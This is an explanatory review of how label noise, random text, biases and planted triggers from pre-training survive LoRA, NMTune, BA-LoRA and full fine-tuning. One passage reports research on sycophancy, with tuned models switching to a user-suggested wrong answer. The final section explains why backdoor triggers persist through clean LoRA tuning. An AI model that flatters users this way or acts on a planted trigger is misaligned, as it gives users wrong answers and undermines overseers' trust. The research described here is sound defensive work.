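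The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues put errors only into the ImageNet classes that match the classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures. A little noise still improved in-domain accuracy, but accuracy began to fall at a lower noise level on tasks involving the affected classes than on unrelated tasks. As before, out-of-domain accuracy fell. By the same logic, mislabelled tumours in a slide collection should harm a tumour detector at a lower noise level than mislabelled organs would.

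### How noise changes the features

To look for the cause, Chen and colleagues passed images from the downstream datasets through the frozen networks and stacked the feature vectors into a matrix F, with one row per image. They calculated its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, and each one's share pᵢ of their sum. From these shares they defined two measures, the singular value entropy (SVE) and the largest singular value ratio (LSVR):

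SVE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and LSVR = −ln p₁.

SVE is the logarithm of the effective rank, so it is high when the features spread evenly over many directions. Suppose a matrix has the singular values 6, 3 and 1. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives

SVE = 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 and LSVR = −ln 0.6 = 0.51.

If the singular values were 4, 3 and 3 instead, SVE would be 1.09 and LSVR 0.92. Despite its name, LSVR rises when the largest value's share falls, because of the minus sign. (One figure caption in the study has LSVR dropping as noise increases, but the definition and the main text both have it rising.)

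More pre-training noise raised both measures. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the network using some of its features to fit the wrong labels. Suppose a pathology model learned in pre-training to name the organ in each tile. With correct labels, training would push it to give all liver tiles nearly the same features. If some liver tiles were labelled "kidney", the model could fit them only by keeping details that distinguish them from other liver tiles. A few of these details might later help a laboratory detect tumours, which would explain the in-domain benefit. With more noise, the model would keep more details that matter only for memorising individual tiles. The strongest direction, which Chen and colleagues associate with patterns that carry over to new kinds of data, would make up a smaller share of the features.

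The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational. SVE kept rising after in-domain accuracy had started to fall, so SVE alone can't distinguish a useful spread from a harmful one. LSVR correlates with out-of-domain accuracy, but so does ImageNet accuracy, and with only five noise levels, almost any quantity that changes steadily with noise would fit about as well. A better test would change the spectrum of a given model and check whether its accuracy changes as the explanation predicts.

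### Reshaping the features with NMTune

NMTune, short for noisy model tuning, comes close to such a test. The user places a small network of two layers between the frozen features F and the head, and trains it to produce new features Z. It needs only the feature vectors, so it works at the same level of access as linear probing. The training objective is

cross-entropy + 0.01 × (L_MSE + L_COV + L_SVD).

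The first extra term keeps the new features close to the old ones, comparing them after rescaling so that overall size does not matter:

L_MSE = ‖F/‖F‖ − Z/‖Z‖‖².

The second term discourages different features from carrying the same information. If C is the covariance matrix of Z and D is the number of features, then

L_COV = (1/D) Σ Cᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The third term rewards a larger share for the top singular value:

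L_SVD = −σ₁/Σσᵢ.

The second term is meant to raise SVE, which spreads the features out, and the third is meant to lower LSVR, which concentrates them. Both can happen at once if the weaker directions become more equal. For example, changing the shares from 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 raises SVE from 0.75 to 0.82 and lowers LSVR from 0.51 to 0.36.

A user with access to the weights can add the same three terms to LoRA. LoRA can already change the features, so this version needs no extra network.

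Chen and colleagues compared NMTune on the deliberately corrupted models with a plain network of the same size, trained without the extra terms. The plain network generally improved scores, but the clean model still scored below the model pre-trained with 5% label noise in-domain. With NMTune, the clean model scored highest in-domain, and the gap between clean and noisy models narrowed out-of-domain. The LoRA version had similar effects on ViT-B-16.

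The in-domain result says something about what NMTune does. If the clean model was behind before and ahead afterwards, it must have gained more than the noisy one. NMTune therefore seems to be partly a general improvement to the features, whatever the state of the pre-training labels. A measure of repair in the narrower sense would compare the two gains:

repair = (noisy model after − noisy model before) − (clean model after − clean model before).

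Suppose a method raises a noisy model's accuracy from 60% to 64% and its clean counterpart's from 63% to 67%. The noisy model has gained four points, but the method has repaired none of the damage from the noise, because the gap between the two models is still three points. NMTune narrowed the out-of-domain gap, so it does seem to undo some of the damage there.

The third term could make other defects worse, because it strengthens the top direction on the assumption that this direction is the most useful. In a pathology model that identifies the medical centre more easily than the disease, the top direction may well represent staining style. Whitening, which Holstege and colleagues used against spurious correlations, instead gives every direction the same variance. Chen and colleagues did not test NMTune on features dominated by a shortcut, so a laboratory would have to compare the two methods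 on tiles from a hospital outside its training data.

NMTune also relies on the user's own labels being mostly right. When Chen and colleagues corrupted those labels as well, NMTune beat linear probing at low noise rates but did worse than linear probing at rates above about 40%.

### Models without a clean twin

Chen and colleagues also tried NMTune on eight widely used models and on an OpenAI service that returns features (usually called embeddings) for text. The table shows average out-of-domain accuracy for the five image models and average out-of-domain score for the language models. The last column shows the share of NMTune's gain over a linear head that the plain network already achieved.

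| Model | Linear head | Plain network | NMTune | Share of gain from the plain network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 44.13 | 45.95 | 46.84 | 67% |
| ResNetv2-152x2 | 40.82 | 41.73 | 42.42 | 57% |
| Swin-L | 50.88 | 51.21 | 52.35 | 22% |
| ConvNext-L | 66.86 | 68.43 | 70.30 | 46% |
| ViT-L | 66.89 | 69.50 | 70.47 | 73% |
| BERT-L | 50.65 | 50.62 | 51.63 | none |
| RoBERTa-L | 44.55 | 45.22 | 47.01 | 27% |
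| GPT-2 | 36.68 | 37.24 | 39.07 | 23% |
| OpenAI embeddings | 44.06 | 51.30 | 53.48 | 77% |

The OpenAI result is the most striking, and Chen and colleagues take it as evidence that users need to mitigate pre-training noise. But 7.24 of the 9.42 points came from the plain network, which has no terms aimed at noise. The plain network also raised the in-domain score by 6.93 points, from 56.96 to 63.89. The similar gains on both kinds of test suggest that the linear head was a poor fit for these embeddings. OpenAI scales each embedding to length one, so its values are small and a linear head needs large weights. Ten passes through the data may not have been enough to reach them.

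The three extra terms added between 0.7 and 2.2 points to the plain network's score in every row of the table. They also added little computing time: the 14 in-domain image tasks took 8.23 hours, compared with 7.96 for the plain network. The table can't show whether the gain came from undoing noise, because none of these models has a counterpart pre-trained on clean data for comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not carry out their detailed analysis on these models because the pre-training data are too large or unavailable.

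For a laboratory that only wants a better tumour detector, the distinction may not matter much. It can train a linear head, a plain network and NMTune, and keep whichever works best on tiles from other hospitals. But a higher score doesn't show that the effects of bad labels are gone.

### Adding similar terms to LoRA

*BA-LoRA* (Chang, Chang and Wu, 2024), short for "bias-alleviating LoRA", applies a similar idea to language models. The method is meant to reduce catastrophic inheritance, the term Chen and colleagues introduced for harm passed down from pre-training data.

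The method builds on PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that initializes the trainable matrices differently. PiSSA splits each weight matrix by its singular values, puts the components with the largest values into the trainable matrices and freezes the rest. The model still starts out unchanged, but training acts on those components immediately.

BA-LoRA then adds three terms to the loss. They act on the model's output scores, while NMTune's terms act on its features. The first penalises differences between the output probabilities of the original and the adapted model. The second encourages variety. For classification, it uses a covariance penalty like NMTune's, and for text generation, it encourages a more even spread of probability over the most likely next tokens. The third encourages output scores that vary mainly along a few strong directions.

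A penalty for departing from the original model could also protect its defects. Suppose the original model gives an urgent pathology report a probability of 0.9 for "routine" and 0.1 for "urgent", and correct adaptation would reverse these numbers. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76.

Chang and colleagues give this term a weight of 0.15 in classification, so the correction adds a penalty of 0.26 (ignoring a step that softens the probabilities). If the report is in the training data with the right label, the correction also lowers the cross-entropy loss from 2.30 to 0.11, which far outweighs the penalty. The term is more likely to preserve a defect when the user's labels provide little evidence against the defect.

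BA-LoRA performed well as a general tuning method. Llama-2-7B solved 55.9% of a set of school mathematics problems when tuned with BA-LoRA, compared with 51.5% with PiSSA and 42.7% with ordinary LoRA. Adding the three terms to ordinary LoRA raised its score to 51.8%. Across five tests of mathematics, programming and conversation, BA-LoRA averaged 26.2, compared with 23.2 for the best competing method, but one programming test accounted for more than four-fifths of that lead.

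None of this involves a known defect in pre-training. To study that, Chang and colleagues compared RoBERTa-base, which learned from relatively well-curated text, with T5-base, which learned from a large web collection. BA-LoRA beat PiSSA by an average of 1.11 points on RoBERTa and 3.26 points on T5. They consider this consistent with BA-LoRA helping more when pre-training is noisier, but the gains on the separate tasks suggest another explanation.

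| Task | BA-LoRA's gain over PiSSA on RoBERTa | Gain on T5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI: relation between two sentences | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| SST-2: positive or negative review | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| QNLI: whether a passage answers a question | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| CoLA: whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.63 | 5.92 |
| MRPC: whether two sentences mean the same | 1.96 | 7.12 |

On the first three tasks, the two models gained about the same amount. Nearly all the difference comes from CoLA and MRPC, which have the smallest training sets. T5 went through each training set only once, while RoBERTa went through CoLA 80 times and MRPC 30 times. With ordinary LoRA, T5 scored 68.38% on MRPC, which is what a model gets by always choosing the more common answer, so it had apparently learned almost nothing from one pass. BA-LoRA's advantage on T5 may therefore come from learning faster when training is short.

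Chang and colleagues call the comparison suggestive, because the two models also differ in architecture and pre-training task. They recommend repeating it with one architecture and controlled amounts of noise, as Chen and colleagues did for images.

The BA-LoRA paper's clearest result on biased data concerns the user's adaptation data, not the pre-training data. The researchers trained RoBERTa on MNLI with the three answers in a ratio of 100 to 10 to 1. The model recognised the rarest answer 5.8% of the time with ordinary LoRA, 26.4% with PiSSA and 61.7% with BA-LoRA. This improvement could matter a great deal to a laboratory with few examples of a rare tumour.

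### Random text in language models

Language models do not need labels from annotators, because the next token serves as the label. The nearest equivalent of a wrong label is a meaningless token, such as gibberish from an incorrectly decoded web page. Ru, Xie and colleagues (*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, 2025) pre-trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on 8 billion tokens of web text with random tokens added. Prediction loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise.

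Their explanation is that gibberish and normal text appear in different contexts. If α is the share of noise, the total loss is then

α × (loss on noise) + (1 − α) × (loss on clean text),

and the model can usually tell from the preceding tokens which kind of text it is reading. It can predict normal text normally and treat all tokens as about equally likely in gibberish. The noise takes up some of the model's capacity but does not contradict what the clean text teaches.

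Wrong image labels differ in this respect because a mislabelled photograph of a snake looks like any other, so training pushes the same prediction toward both the right and the wrong label. The main assumption of Ru and colleagues' theory does not hold for Chen and colleagues' image models, although Ru and colleagues suggest that the theory covers them.

To test whether the noise affected adapted models, Ru and colleagues froze each GPT-2 model and trained a head for four text classification tasks. They also pre-trained one model with 5% noise drawn from a bell curve over the token numbers, so about 95% of the noise came from a band of 2,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens.

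| Noise in pre-training | Average accuracy, linear head | Average accuracy, small network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1%, whole vocabulary | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5%, whole vocabulary | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20%, whole vocabulary | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5%, narrow band | 69.78% | 71.08% |

Noise from the whole vocabulary made no clear difference. Noise from the narrow band lowered the linear head's score by 1.4 points, even though the model trained with it had a lower prediction loss on clean text than the model trained with 5% noise from the whole vocabulary. A low pre-training loss therefore isn't reliable evidence of good features. The drop disappeared when a small network replaced the linear head, so the features still contained the information, but in a form the linear head could not use as well.

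Ru and colleagues also propose a repair for users who have only the features. It adds slight random noise to each feature vector and penalises differences between the training gradients for the original and altered vectors, which makes the head less sensitive to small disturbances. With a linear head, this raised accuracy by 0.89 points for the narrow-band model, 0.16 for the model with 20% noise and 0.69 for the clean model. Subtracting the clean model's gain, as above, leaves a repair of 0.20 points for the narrow-band model and −0.53 for the 20% model. Scores on a single task often varied by more than these amounts between runs. The method also improved results with Llama 3, which nobody had deliberately corrupted, so it looks like another general improvement.

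Wrong image labels always did harm when the user adapted a model to one kind of data and tested it on another. These experiments do not include that kind of test. The closest measurement is the prediction loss on text from Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, where the models with random noise did slightly better than the clean model.

The models were also small. Ru and colleagues repeated the 5% test on a model with 774 million parameters and again found almost no change in loss (2.83 against 2.82). Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained models with up to 5.2 billion parameters, and some of their runs on noisy data diverged. This means the loss rose well above its previous minimum and stayed there for at least 600 steps. They trained 20 copies of each model with different random seeds, and no copy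 diverged on clean data.

Divergence was more common with more noise, and much more common in models with more layers. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs (3 out of 20) with only 5% noise. These runs used noise made up of five different tokens, because smaller noise vocabularies had caused more divergence in earlier tests. The choice of tokens made almost no difference.

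Zhang and colleagues argue that Ru and colleagues missed this effect because they drew noise from the whole vocabulary. The placement of the noise may also have contributed. Ru and colleagues added it at the end of the training set, separate from the normal text, while Zhang and colleagues scattered it through normal documents. With scattered noise, a model has to predict real words from a context full of meaningless tokens, so noise and normal text no longer have separate contexts.

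Zhang and colleagues studied only the stability of pre-training and did not adapt any models. Divergence is mainly a problem for the developer, who can see it in the loss curve and restart the run with cleaner data. Noise like Ru and colleagues' narrow band is more likely to reach users because it does not show up in the loss curve.

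## Do biases learned in pre-training survive adaptation?

Biases learned in pre-training often survive adaptation, but a user who trains the whole model can usually reduce a bias in one particular task with a modest amount of well-chosen data. Much of the apparent disagreement among researchers arises because they measure different things. Some biases that people blame on pre-training barely affect a model's behaviour until later training brings them out.

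### Swapping the tuning data

If two chatbots were built from different pre-trained models and tuned on different instructions, comparing them can't show which of the two caused a difference in their biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the causes by swapping the tuning data, a method they call cross-tuning. They used LoRA to tune two pre-trained language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which gave 12 models.

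They then measured 32 cognitive biases. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model chooses what share of a company's testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. One of the test's two prompts starts with the question of whether the share should be more than 74%. The bias score compares the answers to the two prompts and runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means the answers shifted in the direction typical of people, and a score near 0 means they didn't shift systematically.

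Each model's 32 scores can be treated as a point in a 32-dimensional space. If pre-training determines the biases, the OLMo models should lie close together and far from the T5 models, whatever instructions they learned from. If the instructions determine them, the Tulu-2 models should lie together instead. A standard measure of this is the silhouette score, which for one model is

(b − a)/max(a, b),

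where a is its average distance to the other models in its own group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap.

| Grouping | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By pre-trained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| By instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
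| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Grouping by pre-trained model worked best and was the only one of these groupings to do significantly better than shuffled labels. The effect was modest, though. Models with the same pre-training were on average 11% closer together than models with different pre-training.

The individual biases also vary more than the overall result suggests. The table gives the average score over three seeds for four of them.

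| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

The framing effect and belief bias (judging an argument by how believable it is) varied with the pre-trained model, while loss aversion and negativity bias varied with the instruction data. No single row is strong evidence, because the seeds differed so much. For example, the three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias.

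LoRA favours features that were already common in pre-training, so it may have made pre-training look more important than it is. The framing effect gives reason to suspect this, because the LoRA versions of OLMo scored far higher than those of T5, while in the developers' own fully tuned models OLMo scored lower than T5 (0.35 against 0.44).

Itzhak and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on six fully tuned models that others had made from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. These models also grouped by pre-trained model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

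However, models that share their pre-training also share an architecture. T5 uses separate parts of its network to read the input and write the answer, while OLMo uses a single network for both. The two also differ in size. If the architecture causes some of the biases, cleaning the pre-training data would not remove them. This objection is weaker for the second experiment, because Llama-2 and Mistral are much more alike in design. But in that experiment, one group tuned all three Mistral models and none of the Llama-2 models, so sorting them by pre-trained model also sorts them by who did the tuning.

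To isolate the effect of the pre-training data, researchers would have to pre-train one architecture on different datasets and then tune the resulting models identically. Itzhak and colleagues judged this too expensive.

### Biases that appear after pre-training

OLMo and T5 had almost no belief bias before tuning, scoring 0.04 and −0.03 on valid arguments. After their developers tuned them, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues call what persisted from pre-training a latent bias, a tendency that isn't visible before tuning but affects which biases the model shows afterward.

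Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared models before and after alignment tuning, the training that turns a pre-trained base model into an assistant. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. One kind of cue was a user's remark, such as "I think the answer is C", which tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Other cues were an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the wrong answer the cue suggested when it was present.

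| Model family | Flips by the base model | Flips by the tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the base model almost never followed the cue. The counts partly reflect how many questions each model can answer, because a model can flip only on a question it gets right without a cue. OLMo-2 allows a fairer comparison because its developers released the model at several stages of training. Among questions the model could answer, the flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of alignment tuning.

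A base model might still represent a cue internally without acting on it. To check, Gupta and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's features that separates the prompts where a cue changed the answer from those where it did not:

d = (μ_flip − μ_resist)/‖μ_flip − μ_resist‖.

Here μ_flip and μ_resist are the average feature vectors of the two sets of prompts. Projecting a new prompt's features onto d gives a score. If the direction is useful, prompts that lead to a flip should score higher than prompts that do not. The AUC is the probability that this holds for a random pair with one prompt of each kind, so 0.5 is chance. In the tuned models, the average AUC was between 0.69 and 0.82 on datasets not used to find the direction.

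Base models rarely flipped, so there were too few examples to find a direction in the same way. Gupta and colleagues instead sorted the prompts by whether they had flipped the tuned model, and tested how well the base model's features separated the two sets. The questions themselves could account for some of the difference, so they repeated the test without the cues and subtracted the result. In the four families, the cue added only 0.01 to 0.09 to the AUC. The directions in the tuned models beat random directions by 0.20 to 0.31. Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning strengthens the signal three- to fivefold. This multiple is rough and may be too high, because they subtracted the effect of the questions only for the base models.

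Qwen is an unexplained exception. Its developers used earlier assistant models to filter the pre-training data and to write some of it, so the base model may have learned to behave like an assistant before tuning. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but could not test it. Their study also covered only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters giving one-letter answers. In a pilot test where the models reasoned before answering, the direction was much weaker.

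These results are compatible with cross-tuning. Suppose a tuned model's bias is roughly

bias = m + p + d + random variation,

where m is the average effect of being tuned at all, p depends on the pre-trained model and d on the instruction data. Cross-tuning compares tuned models with each other, so m cancels and only p and d remain. Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows the effect of tuning, including m. A bias can therefore be nearly absent before tuning even if pre-training explains most of the differences afterwards.

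Better alignment tuning may therefore reduce sycophancy and similar biases more than better pre-training data would. A user with access to the model's internals can also subtract the direction d from the features while the model runs. At strengths that preserved at least 90% of already correct answers, subtracting d restored the right answer in 7–20% of flips, compared with less than 5% for a random direction.

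### Overwriting a bias with the user's own data

The strongest evidence that adaptation can correct a pre-trained bias comes from image models. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pre-trained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA portraits, so that its features would respond strongly to gender. As controls, they trained three other networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 portraits to recognise one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes.

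The measure of bias was the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the attribute whom the network labels as having it. For seven of the 11 attributes, starting from the gender network made the result no more biased than starting from the most biased control. It made the result more biased for the other four, which were earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags.

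Inherited bias was more likely to matter when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the tuning data, and when gender was easier to recognise than the attribute. More data reduced the effect. The gender network and the control ended up about equally biased with about 512 portraits for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

A user with few images can instead change the mix. In an experiment by Wang and Russakovsky, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in both the tuning data and the test data. MoCo, a widely used pre-trained model, then had a false positive rate 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. When they raised that share to 30% in the tuning data, the gap fell to 27 points and the AUC for recognising eye bags stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the gap fell to 5 points and the AUC to 0.85.

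Achieving these figures required new images, because the total stayed at 1,024. Giving more weight to existing images also reduced the gap, but by less. A weighting equivalent to 30% lowered it from 45 points to 34, and one equivalent to 40% lowered it to 17.

The 46-point gap includes bias from the tuning data and any bias MoCo already had from pre-training. The experiment shows that a user can offset the total, but not how much of the pre-training bias disappears. Only the total matters to someone who just wants a fair eye-bag detector. But if they later apply the same network to another task, a pre-training bias that the first tuning data offset without removing could matter again.

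Wang and Russakovsky also tested what happens when pre-training has left something out. They tuned networks on 128 photographs of household objects, of which 90% came from COCO, where most pictures are from richer regions, and 10% from Dollar Street, a more geographically varied collection. On new Dollar Street photographs, a network pre-trained on ImageNet identified 8.4% of the objects correctly, and one pre-trained on GeoDE, a deliberately diverse collection, identified 13.1%. When the Dollar Street share of the tuning data rose to 20%, a change of about 13 photographs, the ImageNet network reached 21.7%. Adding a few relevant examples therefore helped more than using the better pre-trained network, though accuracy was low throughout and a working product would need far more data.

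Salman and colleagues had found that bias persisted more, and Wang and Russakovsky think this is probably because Salman and colleagues froze layers. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, because in the earlier experiment on faces the sensitivity to gender remained even when every layer could change. Salman and colleagues also used a stricter measure than Wang and Russakovsky, testing whether any inherited sensitivity remained rather than whether the gap in false positives was small.

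### When changing the data is not enough

In language models, changing the balance of the tuning data has sometimes failed. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to name a person's occupation from an online biography and, separately, to detect toxic comments. They used over 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed, and nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

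They first tried to remove bias before fine-tuning. Their method finds directions v₁, v₂ and so on that represent the bias and subtracts them from each word's vector h:

h' = h − γ Σ(h·vⱼ)vⱼ.

With γ = 1, this removes the bias directions completely. If h is (3, 2) and the bias lies along the second coordinate, the result is (3, 0). The method reduced the bias of the pre-trained model, but the fine-tuned classifier barely changed. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography written with "he" as from one written with "she". Even γ = 50, which would turn (3, 2) into (3, −98), left almost the same pattern across occupations (correlation 0.96).

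The biographies seem to be the main source of this bias. A network trained on them without pre-training developed nearly the same disparities. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the classifier's accuracy for women relative to men. A large change in the pre-trained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative accuracy.

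Balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation made almost no difference, although by this reasoning it should have helped. Steed and colleagues point out that resampling doesn't change the sentences in which words appear. If female and male surgeons describe their work differently, balancing their numbers leaves those differences in place. Wang and Russakovsky had an easier problem, since the network could detect gender directly and changing the proportions made gender less useful as a shortcut.

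The toxicity task gives clearer evidence that a bias can survive from pre-training. The classifier often judged harmless comments toxic if they contained a word such as "gay". Steed and colleagues removed from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms. In a network without pre-training, the original pattern of bias then disappeared (correlation 0.09). In pre-trained RoBERTa, the pattern remained almost unchanged (0.93), and the classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. RoBERTa had evidently learned the association from its pre-training text, and the scrubbed data contained nothing to contradict it.

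Similarly, if the hospital laboratory's language model treats reports from a famous cancer centre as urgent, deleting the centre's name from the training reports would not change that association. Adding many routine reports from the centre to them would work better.

Removing a bias before fine-tuning can still work if the method changes more of the network. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes training the whole encoder (the part that computes the features) on one or more related tasks, with an extra objective that penalises bias. A user then attaches a new head and fine-tunes the model normally. This reduced bias in four tasks, including hate speech detection and occupation prediction. Steed and colleagues consider their results consistent with this finding, because both suggest that training can partly overwrite biases from pre-training.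 Subtracting a few directions from the word vectors changes much less of the network, and the model can relearn the same associations from the user's data during fine-tuning.

Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) notes that the studies reporting little transfer of bias had fine-tuned their models. It found that when models were adapted with prompts, their original gender bias correlated strongly with their bias in the new task, even when the prompt told them to be fair. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, reports correlations of at least 0.94 for gender when models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and in question answering, at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion. None of the prompts meant to reduce bias did so consistently across models, tasks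 and groups.

A correlation measures whether the pattern of biases persists, not how strong the biases are. If a prompt cut every bias in half, the correlation between the biases before and after would still be 1. The finding that no debiasing prompt worked consistently is therefore better evidence of persistence than the correlations are.

### Does LoRA preserve bias more than full fine-tuning?

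In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) examined 49,982 add-on modules on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, and found that 48,007 of them (96%) used LoRA. If LoRA preserved more bias than full fine-tuning, the problem would be widespread. Two studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about whether it does.

In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) tried to make language models less toxic. They collected harmful completions of prompts about gender and sexual orientation, had another model write positive alternatives, and trained the original model on the alternatives. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions. LoRA removed fewer, and at low ranks the model behaved much as it had before.

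*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent difference in fairness between LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA was fairer on some tasks and less fair on others.

| | Das and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | GPT-2, BERT, OPT 1.3B, Llama-2 7B | ViT-Base, Swin-v2-Large, Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B |
| LoRA ranks | 2 to 64 | Up to 768 for images and 4,096 for translation |
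| Training data | Positive text meant to reduce toxicity, and reviews | Hate speech, faces, translations and reviews, not meant to teach fairness |
| Main measures | Share of toxic completions, accuracy on the rarer class | Differences between demographic groups, gender bias in text |
| Repetition | Usually one run | Five seeds for classification |
| Task performance | LoRA often behind full fine-tuning | LoRA matched to full fine-tuning |

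Das and colleagues tested whether LoRA can learn a correction, while Ding and colleagues tested whether it makes a model less fair as a side effect of learning something else. Ding and colleagues avoided training data that would teach fairness because they wanted results that would carry over to ordinary tasks. LoRA could therefore pass their test and still be worse at removing an existing bias.

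The most important difference is probably how well the LoRA models had learned their tasks. Das and colleagues report one learning rate for each task and usually trained for a single pass through the data. If they used the same rate for both methods, their LoRA models may have learned too little, since LoRA needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. Their measurements fit this explanation, because the LoRA models' predictions differed much less from the original model's than the fully tuned model's did. Ding and colleagues raised the rank where necessary until LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning. In translation, fairness hardly changed with rank once the rank was high enough for good translations.

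The toxicity results are somewhat less certain because Das and colleagues used the same model, Tulu, to write the positive examples and to judge which completions were toxic. A model that learned to imitate Tulu's style might score well partly because of that style. They checked Tulu's judgments against human labels and found them reliable on harmless sentences, but Tulu missed some harmful sentences whose meaning depends on context.

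Their other experiment concerns fairness in a looser sense, because the "groups" are the two possible answers, positive and negative, rather than groups of people. They removed some of the examples of one kind, trained models to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and compared accuracy on the two. Like the BA-LoRA test on unbalanced data, the experiment measures how well a method learns a rare answer. At one level of imbalance, the accuracy gap for GPT-2 on a set of short sentences was 17.4 points with rank-2 LoRA and 8.8 with full fine-tuning. For the larger OPT 1.3B, the gaps were 6.9 and 7.4, so LoRA had no disadvantage.

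Ding and colleagues also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at estimating people's ages from photographs of their faces. LoRA was less accurate for Black people when both methods started from ViT-Base, but equally accurate when they started from the larger and more capable Swin-v2-Large, so low rank alone evidently does not make a model unfair.

Ding and colleagues' results for generated text are less certain, because small language models can prefer a particular word regardless of the question. When asked yes-or-no questions about who had written 50,000 restaurant reviews, the fully tuned Llama-2 answered "yes" more than 99% of the time and the LoRA version answered "no" 99% of the time. This gap could be mistaken for a large difference in gender bias. To reduce the problem, they relied mainly on prompts that the model completes with "male" or "female".

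A decisive test, which neither study ran, would start with a model that has a known bias and train it on data that contradict the bias. Researchers would find the best learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, stop training when both performed equally well on the task, and compare how much of the bias was left.

Taraghi and colleagues ran a larger test of side effects, but did not include full fine-tuning. They tuned four assistant models on harmless conversations with LoRA, a related method called IA³, and two methods that train vectors in the prompt. Across 235 tuned models, LoRA and IA³ generally disturbed fairness less than the two prompt methods did, which is an advantage only if the original model is reasonably fair. The starting model also made a large difference. With the same tuning data and methods, Llama's safety and fairness stayed comparatively stable, while Mistral's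 varied the most.

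## Why do planted triggers often survive LoRA tuning on clean data?

Planted triggers often survive because tuning on clean data does not penalise the model for responding to them, so it can remove a trigger only as a side effect. LoRA usually disturbs the original model less than full fine-tuning does, which makes that side effect less likely. Full fine-tuning doesn't dependably remove triggers either, and the most reliable methods require the user to know the trigger.

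### Why clean data give no direct signal

A planted phrase can make a language model label any report "routine". As with the green square, the clean data contains no information about this trigger, because the phrase never appears in the hospital laboratory's clean reports. A repaired copy that differs from the poisoned model only when the phrase appears would have exactly the same loss on those reports, so training on them does not favour it.

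The backdoor can still disappear by accident. In a text classifier, a rare trigger word has its own input vector, which gets no gradient unless the word appears in the tuning data. But the later matrices also process ordinary words, and changing them can break the link between the trigger and the planted answer. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) describe this as catastrophic forgetting, which is desirable here. LoRA normally leaves the input vectors frozen and changes the later matrices only through its low-rank correction.

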